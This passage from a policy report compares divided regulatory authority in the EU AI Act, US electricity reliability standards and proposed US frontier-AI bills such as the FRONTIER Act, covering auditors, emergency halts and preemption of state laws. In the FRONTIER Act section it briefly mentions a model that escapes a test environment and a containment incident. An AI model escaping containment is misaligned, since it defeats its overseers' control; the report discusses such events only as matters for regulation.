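The code might also have failed the Commission's checklist for standards. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but Commitment 8 is almost entirely about competence and resources. The Commission cannot apply this criterion rigidly, since it approved EN 18286, which deals with how companies organise themselves. Another criterion calls for reproducible tests, while the code largely lets developers choose their own tests and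 limits. The experts finished sooner partly because they postponed many of the hardest questions, which the AI Office must now answer one company at a time.

Procedure probably also explains some of the gap. The code's chairs could settle disagreements themselves, but JTC 21 must seek consensus and then put each draft through a 12-week enquiry. The October 2025 reforms changed this procedure but not who had authority over the standards, and the risk management and logging drafts reached enquiry seven months later. This is modest evidence that the committee's procedures had been slowing it down, though the drafts may have been nearly ready anyway.

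A better comparison may come later. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. If the Commission requests one, CEN and CENELEC will have to write rules that cover the same companies and risks as the code and have the same enforcer. If that standard were long delayed, the drafting procedure and the level of detail would be likelier causes than the number of companies or who enforces the law.

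## Electricity reliability standards before and after 2005

For almost forty years the American electricity industry wrote its own reliability rules, and nobody could fine a utility for breaking them. In 2005 Congress made such rules enforceable but divided the work between two bodies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private organisation, drafts the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, decides whether they become binding. FERC can reject a draft or order a new one, but it may not write the text itself.

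### The blackout of August 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power went out across parts of eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, and some places had no electricity for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

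NERC, whose "C" then stood for "Council", was a voluntary body founded in 1968, three years after an earlier blackout. It set standards for running the grid and monitored whether utilities followed them. It relied on peer pressure and each utility's interest in a stable grid to get them to comply. Ten regional councils of electricity companies and other interested parties funded NERC, and the members voted on its standards.

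NERC's investigators found seven violations of those standards in the events that led to the blackout. FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the trouble began, committed four of them. After it lost a major transmission line that afternoon, its operators failed to return the system to a safe state within the 30 minutes allowed, and they did not adequately warn neighbouring systems. The other three violations involved MISO and PJM, which coordinate the grid across many utilities. MISO, for instance, was monitoring the grid with outdated data.

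Before 2005, NERC could not penalise anyone for violating its reliability standards, or even make a utility fix a problem that an audit had found. CAISI is in much the same position when a developer's model fails a test.

Penalties alone might not have prevented the blackout, because some standards were vague or missing. FirstEnergy lost three major lines after it let trees grow too close to them, and NERC had no specific requirements for managing trees. Some existing standards were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could treat inadequate practices as compliant. NERC and the industry knew about some of these weaknesses but were slow to fix them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force held the companies that drafted and voted on the standards at least as responsible as NERC.

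The task force concluded that clear, mandatory standards might have stopped the blackout from starting, and it called for substantial penalties. The idea was already before the U.S. Congress in 2001, when a bill called the *National Electricity Reliability Act* proposed adding a section 215 on a reliability organisation to the Federal Power Act. A section 215 did not become law until August 2005, two years after the blackout.

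### What FERC can order and what NERC must write

The current text of Section 215 lets FERC certify one organisation to develop and enforce standards for the bulk power system, which excludes local distribution. FERC chose NERC in 2006. The organisation must be independent of the companies it regulates, though they have a say in choosing its directors and drafting its standards. Electricity users pay its fees, so a utility can't cut off its funding by resigning, as a member of a voluntary association could.

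NERC files each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it if it is reasonable, fair and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but must judge effects on competition for itself. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back. It can also order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter. Once FERC approves a standard, the companies it covers must comply.

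If NERC proposes that utilities inspect the trees near their lines every three years, and FERC thinks they should do it every year, FERC can reject the draft, or approve it and order NERC to propose a stricter one. It cannot edit the draft, so it has to wait for NERC either way. The European Commission can avoid this problem by writing common specifications itself.

NERC can penalise a company after giving it notice and a chance to be heard, and it can delegate enforcement to regional organisations. A penalty takes effect no sooner than 31 days after NERC files it with FERC, which can change it or set it aside. FERC can also penalise a company directly, or act against NERC if NERC disobeys an order. Neither body can order anyone to build a new power plant or transmission line.

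In August 2026 the maximum penalty under this part of the Federal Power Act was $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. A 30-day violation could cost a company up to about $47.5 million. Most penalties are far smaller. One of the largest came in 2009, when Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement with FERC and NERC over a 2008 blackout in Florida.

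### Binding first, improved later

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), better known as Order 693, made most of the voluntary rules compulsory. NERC had submitted 107 standards, and FERC approved 83 of them on 16 March 2007. The order took effect on 18 June, 22 months after section 215 became law.

FERC told NERC to significantly improve 56 of these 83 standards, and it left another 24 pending until it had more information (Federal Register, 2007). Utilities had to comply with the 56 imperfect standards in the meantime. To soften the change, FERC told enforcers to concentrate on the most serious violations until the end of the year.

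The improvements came slowly. In 2013, NERC still had to address more than 150 of FERC's instructions to change standards. FERC withdrew 41 instructions that year because it thought dropping them would have little or no effect on reliability.

NERC wrote standards and monitored compliance both before and after 2005, so combining those jobs cannot explain why the standards became binding. The 2005 changes added penalties and a regulator that could require NERC to improve a standard. This suggests that the power to impose sanctions mattered more than having one organisation both write standards and monitor compliance, although the comparison is imperfect because Congress also required NERC to be more independent of the industry.

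### Three versions of a cold-weather standard

The power to order a standard is useful only if the regulator uses it. According to the Federal Register (2024), FERC has emphasised that the industry knew from at least 2011 that it needed to prepare power plants for cold weather. Advice to do so remained voluntary for the next decade.

In February 2021, extreme cold hit Texas and the south-central United States, and operators had to cut power to keep the grid from collapsing. It was the largest controlled outage in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025).

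NERC was already preparing some narrower standards on emergency plans and data sharing, and FERC approved them that August. EOP-012, the standard on protecting the plants, took much longer.

| Period | Step | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2021 | FERC and NERC staff investigate and make 28 recommendations | 9 months |
| November 2021 to October 2022 | NERC drafts the first version | 11 months |
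| October 2022 to February 2023 | FERC reviews and approves it, but orders changes within a year | 4 months |
| February 2023 to February 2024 | NERC drafts the second version | 12 months |
| February to June 2024 | FERC reviews and approves it, but orders more changes within nine months | 4 months |
| June 2024 to April 2025 | NERC drafts the third version | 9½ months |
| April to September 2025 | FERC reviews and approves it | 5 months |

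The third version of EOP-012 took effect on 1 October 2025, about 55 months after the outages. For much of that time, no version was binding on power plants. In June 2024, after three more winters, the first version was still "approved, but not yet effective" (FERC, 2024). The second version replaced it and became binding that October.

NERC's drafting took about 33 of the 55 months, and FERC's reviews took about 13. NERC spent some of the drafting time trying to win votes, because a draft normally needs 67 per cent approval from industry voters. A draft of the second version failed its ballot as the deadline of 16 February 2024 approached, and Utility Dive reported that NERC's board might have to act alone. The industry then approved the text in the third round, according to RTO Insider.

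The third version did worse. NERC reported that its last draft received 44.54 per cent approval, about two percentage points more than the previous draft. In January 2025 NERC's board used a special rule that lets it adopt a standard the industry has voted down. Members of the drafting team and NERC's staff then prepared a new text, which NERC filed on 10 April, two weeks after FERC's deadline.

The drafts still failed in company ballots despite FERC's deadlines, but the deadlines gave NERC's board a reason to stop seeking the companies' approval. Before 2005, the failed ballots would probably have ended the effort. NERC planned for the third version to take effect in January 2026. FERC left the requirements unchanged but moved the date to October 2025, which put the standard in force before winter began.

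The binding standard gives owners up to 24 months to fix existing freeze protection and up to 48 months to add new protection. A plant that needs new equipment could comply and still freeze in January 2028.

The revisions mostly concerned waivers. Earlier versions let an owner decline a protective measure on grounds such as cost or "good business practices". Under the third version, an owner must cite a reason covered by the standard's criteria, and the enforcement authority, usually a regional organisation, must confirm that it applies. The owner must also review each waiver at least every 36 months. By contrast, tenants in a federal building can vote against new windows without outside confirmation.

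An owner can still get a waiver if the cost of protection would lead it to close a plant early or abandon a new one. The advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators told FERC that these reasons were too subjective. FERC kept them, partly because it thought companies needed certainty after years of revisions. But it ordered NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to October 2034, how many waivers owners request and how many the enforcers approve. If the enforcers approve too many, FERC will have the evidence to order a fourth version.

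### Proposals to copy the model for AI

The main proposals for a similar body for AI draw on finance rather than electricity, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. In April 2026, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposed a federally supervised body that could impose safety requirements before a model's release. Its author wrote in Lawfare that part of the infrastructure already existed, because every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to the same industry group.

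Google proposed its own version in June and called it a "FARO", according to Lawfare. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body with a board of independent technical experts. The industry would fund it, and it would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also names Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter.

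Unlike FERC, the SEC, which supervises FINRA, can change the rules of self-regulatory bodies and write its own. Congress strengthened this authority in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short, according to the Cato Institute (2026). An AI regulator with the same authority could correct a weak standard itself instead of going through three rounds of drafting. The Cato Institute considers some of this shift toward government control justified, but its account suggests that a private AI regulator might also lose much of its independence from government.

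The nuclear industry provides another precedent. Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams inspect plants, grade them and report the results to the companies' chief executives. INPO cannot fine anyone, but the industry's insurer takes its grades into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant. Operators also have good reason to press each other on safety, since one accident could turn the public against every plant. Frontier developers may have a similar incentive, but they have no comparable insurer or regulator.

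### How well electricity compares with AI

Suppose Congress created an AI counterpart to NERC, and the new body proposed that no developer may release a model that completes a simulated attack on a water utility more than once in 100 attempts. If a federal agency approved this limit, a developer could face a penalty for releasing a model that succeeded six times in 100 attempts, even if its own framework allowed the release.

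A limit like this would be difficult to pass by industry vote. FERC counts 1,314 American companies that own generators, while only six companies signed the White House Accord. If a standard needed the support of two-thirds of those six, any three could block it. Congress could also give votes to customers, insurers and academics, but many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

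The April proposal reasonably answers the fear that the industry would capture the regulator. Technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and a formal body would replace some of that with a public process in which government and outsiders have a role. But the cold-weather standard got through its ballots because the board could overrule the industry, not because the process was formal, so an AI body would need a similar power.

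Electrical engineers could also define their requirements precisely. One of NERC's voluntary rules required operators to keep the grid stable after its most serious single failure, which engineers can simulate. For EOP-012, they use local records to calculate a design temperature, roughly the temperature below which only 0.2 per cent of winter hours since 2000 have fallen, or about four hours a winter. Model testers have no comparable way to calculate how much help for an attacker is too much, and their results depend on how they set up the test.

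NERC had nearly four decades of practice when it submitted its 107 standards, yet FERC still found that two-thirds of those it approved needed significant work. An AI body would start with much less, mainly company frameworks, Europe's code of practice and some shared tests. It could still follow FERC's example and make a modest minimum binding before improving it. The risk is that developers would train their models to pass a poor early test.

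Supporters also expect a private body to be quick. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. That is true, but private standard-setting can also be too slow, since frontier developers release several generations of models in the time it took to finish EOP-012. A faster body would need, from the start, a small drafting team, short deadlines and a board willing to overrule its members.

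A private regulator also faces legal limits. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to a FINRA for AI on constitutional grounds. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the central limit on self-regulation. A statute like section 215 would help with both problems, because a government agency approves NERC's standards before they become binding and can review its penalties. Only Congress could compel every developer to join such a body, and some bills now before it would rely on licensed auditors instead.

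## Bills in Congress that would create a federal authority

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write binding rules for frontier developers and license some of the auditors who check them. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model. By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce this one.

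### How a 269-page draft became H.R. 9925

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes sections on frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The draft would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models and hire outside auditors, and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It would also have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

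In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how developers build AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze on state regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected the industry to use the freeze in court against state laws.

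The FRONTIER Act keeps much of the draft's plan for frontier models and tightens some of it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and that the bill adds a public register of the larger developers. The bill also drops the draft's whistleblower protections. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue to report violations. This is slightly too strong, since any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident to the Under Secretary. But the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

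### Who must do what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would sort developers into three tiers. Each tier would have its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
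| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

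A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory funded by investors could spend $20 billion, sell nothing and stay in the lowest tier. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the act.

Each large developer would write its own framework, as in California, New York and Illinois, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations on what every framework must contain. The regulations could, for example, rule out a framework that promises only to "consider" the results of cyber tests, and require a definite limit. It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could choose that limit, because the bill refers to thresholds that the developer uses, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's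 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

The water-utility model fits the FRONTIER Act better than it fits the state laws. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the state laws, but it also covers non-public help with cyber weapons, even when a person directs the attack.

Developers would also have to report more incidents, including the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer whose model briefly escaped from a test environment could argue that its staff had been in control throughout. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic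 co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containing models.

### Auditors who need a licence

The bill would require all large developers to have an annual outside audit of whether they followed their frameworks. The auditors would not need a licence. Very large developers would also need a check of whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough, which only an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary could do.

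To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. So in practice, the auditors would draft many of the technical standards and the Under Secretary would approve them.

Auditors must apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that someone uses the model to poison a city's water. The bill gives no method for comparing the two, and competent auditors could easily disagree. Since each developer hires its own auditor, it would have a reason to look for one that puts a high value on the benefits.

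Auditors would have a reason to report problems even when they are unsure. The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer failed to make. However, victims of a disaster could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

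The bill requires very large developers to hire a verification organisation within a year of the first suitable licence being issued, but it sets no deadline for issuing that licence. An Under Secretary who disliked the scheme could postpone it indefinitely by rejecting every applicant as inadequate.

### One failed audit under the July text

Suppose the July version is law, and on 1 March 2029 a verification organisation finds a very large developer's safeguards inadequate because its model still guides amateurs through attacks on water utilities. The organisation recommends further training so that the model refuses.

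The report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it. State attorneys general who have opted in to the federal scheme also receive it. By 15 March the developer must tell the auditor what it has done or intends to do in response. The auditor then has a week to say in writing whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the auditor's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

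Suppose the developer answers that it will monitor the situation, and the auditor calls this inadequate. The developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to file these documents or for obstructing the auditor, but no clause plainly requires it to make the repair. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This seems to concern auditors, though a lawyer might try to apply it to developers. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment, but it would probably produce the same finding.

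The Attorney General would have a better case if the developer had violated its own framework, or if the framework fell short of the Under Secretary's regulations. A court could then order the developer to comply and impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. State attorneys general who had opted in could bring the same case, although a federal suit would block or pause theirs. A developer could follow a framework that met the minimum rules and still have inadequate safeguards, in which case none of these officials would have a clear way to make it act.

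### Halting a model in an emergency

The Commerce Secretary may also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The order can cover development and internal use as well as release, and it must describe any fix that would end the danger. A developer that disobeys could owe up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violate an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

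The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if there is no time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

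How often the Secretary could use this power depends on a loose definition. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is already defined as a foreseeable chance of a disaster. Read literally, the definition covers any model that now has a material chance of contributing to a disaster, even if nobody expects an attack this year. The Secretary could then act on many failed audits, including the one in the example. A court might hold that "imminent" must mean more than a present chance, in which case the Secretary could not act on most of them, and the only pressure on the developer would come from publicity and its own conscience.

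### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and said the full text would follow, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text had still not appeared ten days later. Lawyers can therefore test the wording of the July bill but not that of the revision, which is public only as a summary.

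According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would now override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and make developers disclose, and let auditors check, any recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does most of the work of developing its own successors. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

None of those three changes would resolve the failed audit. That would take someone with the power to issue a corrective order, which would require the developer to repair the model, without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent. If the final text gave this power, backed by penalties and the courts, to a new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, the office would read the auditor's opinion at the end of March 2029 and could order the extra training in April. If the developer refused, a judge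 could enforce the order while fines accumulated. The developer could still argue that the auditor was wrong, but it could no longer choose to accept the risk, as tenants of a federal building can.

The bill could also let the government assign evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. The office would then need enough qualified evaluators to assign, and it would share the blame for a bad choice.

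### Which state laws would survive

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" may lead to disputes, because California's duties took effect in January 2026 and a state could argue that they are not new. States could still protect children, apply general laws such as consumer protection, and set rules for companies that use AI without developing it.

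The June draft's freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, but section 9 has no end date. It also has no delayed start, so state duties could end on the day the president signed the bill, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. The section also protects developers that are not subject to the federal duties, so a state could not require a catastrophic-risk report from a company whose model falls below 10^26 operations, even though the federal act would not require one either.

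Trahan's "floor preemption" would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is clearly weaker than a 72-hour federal deadline. The Illinois law is harder to rank. Its annual audit is broader than the federal audit in the July text because it covers a developer's transparency duties as well as its framework, but the law lacks the federal bill's provision that each day of a violation counts separately. A judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

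Industry groups dislike the floor because developers might still face different rules in different states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not". The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this is weak evidence because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption.

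On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, a floor and a single standard would differ little at first, but the difference would grow when a state responded to a new danger before Congress did. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thought even a three-year freeze was too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI".

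### Plans that divide the powers differently

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, deals most directly with bad test results before release. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, MeriTalk reports. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

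Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, concerns CAISI's legal status and funding. On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish, and steady funding would help it hire, but neither would require developers to act on its findings.

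| | FRONTIER Act, July text | American AI Security Act | CAISI provisions of the June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Developers write frameworks; auditors propose tests; the Under Secretary sets minimum contents | Commerce Department, with the Pentagon, NSA and others | CAISI, as voluntary guidance |
| Adoption | Under Secretary, by regulation | Commerce Department, by regulation | Nobody |
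| Checking | Auditors hired by the developer; the Under Secretary can order more assessments | NSA | CAISI |
| Sanctioning | Courts; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Release generally waits for the NSA's recommendations | Nobody |
| Waiver | No individual waivers; the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds | Release may go ahead if the review is late | Not needed |

Senator Marsha Blackburn's plan would divide AI safety oversight among existing agencies. According to a summary from her office, the Federal Trade Commission would write rules on minimum reasonable safeguards, and developers would report on catastrophic risks to the Department of Homeland Security. The White House science office would recommend updates every year. The plan would also preempt state laws on catastrophic risk. It would avoid the delay of building a new office, but the agency writing the safeguard rules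 would not receive the developers' risk reports.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would instead create a board inside CISA, with no power to regulate or punish anyone, to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Companies may speak more freely to a board that cannot fine them. Its findings would help whoever writes the standards, but only after an incident had occurred.

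Some proposals are not yet bills. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The outline does not commit them to a division of powers. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, a government power to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks, and liability rules. The Federation of American Scientists would move much of the checking to federally funded research centres and leave the final decision with officials.

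In May 2023, before any of the three measures in the table, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. None of the three measures centralises authority that much, although Gottheimer's comes close for individual models.

### Eight committees and a new majority

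Congress also divides authority among its committees. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it covered subjects ranging from school curricula to cybersecurity. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's authors split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor.

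The split helped the easier parts advance, but not the hardest. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Subramanyam had pressed for a committee vote in September, but that month Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", was hoping for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. Instead, his co-author was rewriting the bill at the end of November.

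Splitting the draft also put the regulator and the body that would do its testing in separate bills. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, and it authorises no money for the Under Secretary beyond fees that cover the cost of registration. CAISI's funding is in a bill from a different committee. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have few people to test anything. Passing only the CAISI bill would improve the tests, but nobody would have to act on the results. Gottheimer's bill went to both Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence Committee, so two chairs would have to find time for it.

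Some members of Congress want one committee to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Some Democrats about to lead existing committees have been working against the idea because they would lose jurisdiction to a new panel, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers but lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

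A select committee could hear all the arguments in one place and write a single bill. But many select committees are only allowed to investigate and recommend, so the bill would still go to the existing committees unless the House gave the select committee power to send it to the floor. Granting that power would take jurisdiction away from committee chairs who have just won it.

In January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They could pass Trahan's version in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in February it told Utah's Senate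 leader that a Republican bill requiring public safety plans was "unfixable".

Obernolte's support therefore matters beyond the House vote count, because a bill with Republican sponsors is easier for the president to sign. Trahan would have to negotiate over concessions, including on stronger state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

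### Objections to a single regulator

Critics fear first that the industry would capture a regulator. The office would need people who understand frontier models, so it will hire from the companies that build them, and its staff may expect to go back. Another problem is that the July text lets companies choose the auditors who judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top ratings proved badly wrong. The bill requires auditors to disclose their funding and has GAO report every year on whether they are independent. Taking away the developer's choice of auditor would do more to protect that independence.

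Large companies may also welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals, and Altman's proposal raised this suspicion in 2023. The bill's tiers largely address this concern, because the most expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

A regulator can also be wrong. If the Under Secretary approved a test that missed a type of attack, developers across the industry could pass it and release models with the same weakness. Licensing several auditors with different methods reduces this risk, and so would stricter state laws under Trahan's floor. A regulator could also shut down a safe model by mistake. Emergency orders expire, and the Secretary must show evidence for them, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A developer could lose about six weeks before a judge considered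 whether the Secretary had been right.

A mistaken finding would affect some researchers more than customers, because an emergency order can stop training and internal use. The order normally extends to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so one mistake could halt a whole line of research. For ordinary work, however, the July text would slow developers less than Gottheimer's bill, because they could release a model without waiting for approval.

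The fear of political misuse has the most recent evidence. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. The department withdrew the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act would give final authority to the Secretary of Commerce, who would appoint the Under Secretary and could overrule them. The Secretary could also choose the officer who hears a developer's first appeal.

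Obernolte and Trahan's bill includes some safeguards. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials acting outside it could not enforce their decision, and the developer could sue. But officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction. In June, for example, they might have cited concerns about foreigners getting access to the models, which export controls are meant to address.

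## Why divided authority stalls, and how frontier AI differs from federal buildings

None of the eight arrangements gives all five powers to one body. The White House Accord comes closest, because the companies hold every power except punishment. The last row of the completed table describes the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

| Arrangement | Who drafts? | Who adopts? | Who checks? | Who can sanction? | Who can waive? |
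|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal building security | Interagency Security Committee | The president, by executive order | Homeland Security | Nobody with a power designed for it | Tenant agencies |
| AI used by US agencies | OMB | OMB, by memorandum | Each agency and its inspector general | OMB, through technology budgets | Each agency's chief AI officer |
| Federal testing of frontier models | Treasury, War and Homeland Security | Nobody | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer consents | Nobody under the framework; Commerce has export controls | No waiver needed |
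| White House Accord | The companies | Each company | Its own staff and an auditor it hires | Nobody under the Accord; the FTC for deception | Each company |
| State laws | Legislatures choose the topics; developers write the frameworks | Legislatures | Attorneys General, by investigation; hired auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Attorneys General, through the courts | Nobody, but developers can amend their frameworks |
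| EU AI Act | CEN and CENELEC; independent experts for the code | EU legislators set the duties; the Commission approves the details | National authorities; the AI Office | National authorities; the Commission | National authorities, temporarily, for high-risk systems |
| Electricity reliability | NERC | FERC | NERC and regional organisations | NERC, subject to FERC's review; FERC | Regional enforcers, under the cold-weather standard |
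| Bills before Congress | Developers and auditors, within federal minimum rules | The Under Secretary for AI Security | Auditors that developers hire | Courts; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Nobody, in individual cases |

### Four ways to stall

A standard can stall at four points: when the drafters can't agree on a text, when nobody adopts it, when nobody checks compliance, or when nobody can penalize those who don't comply.

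| Arrangement | Where it stalls | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal building security | Cost; also checking, until 2023 | Agencies carried out fewer than 1,800 of more than 32,000 recommended measures |
| AI used by US agencies | Checking and cost | More than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information |
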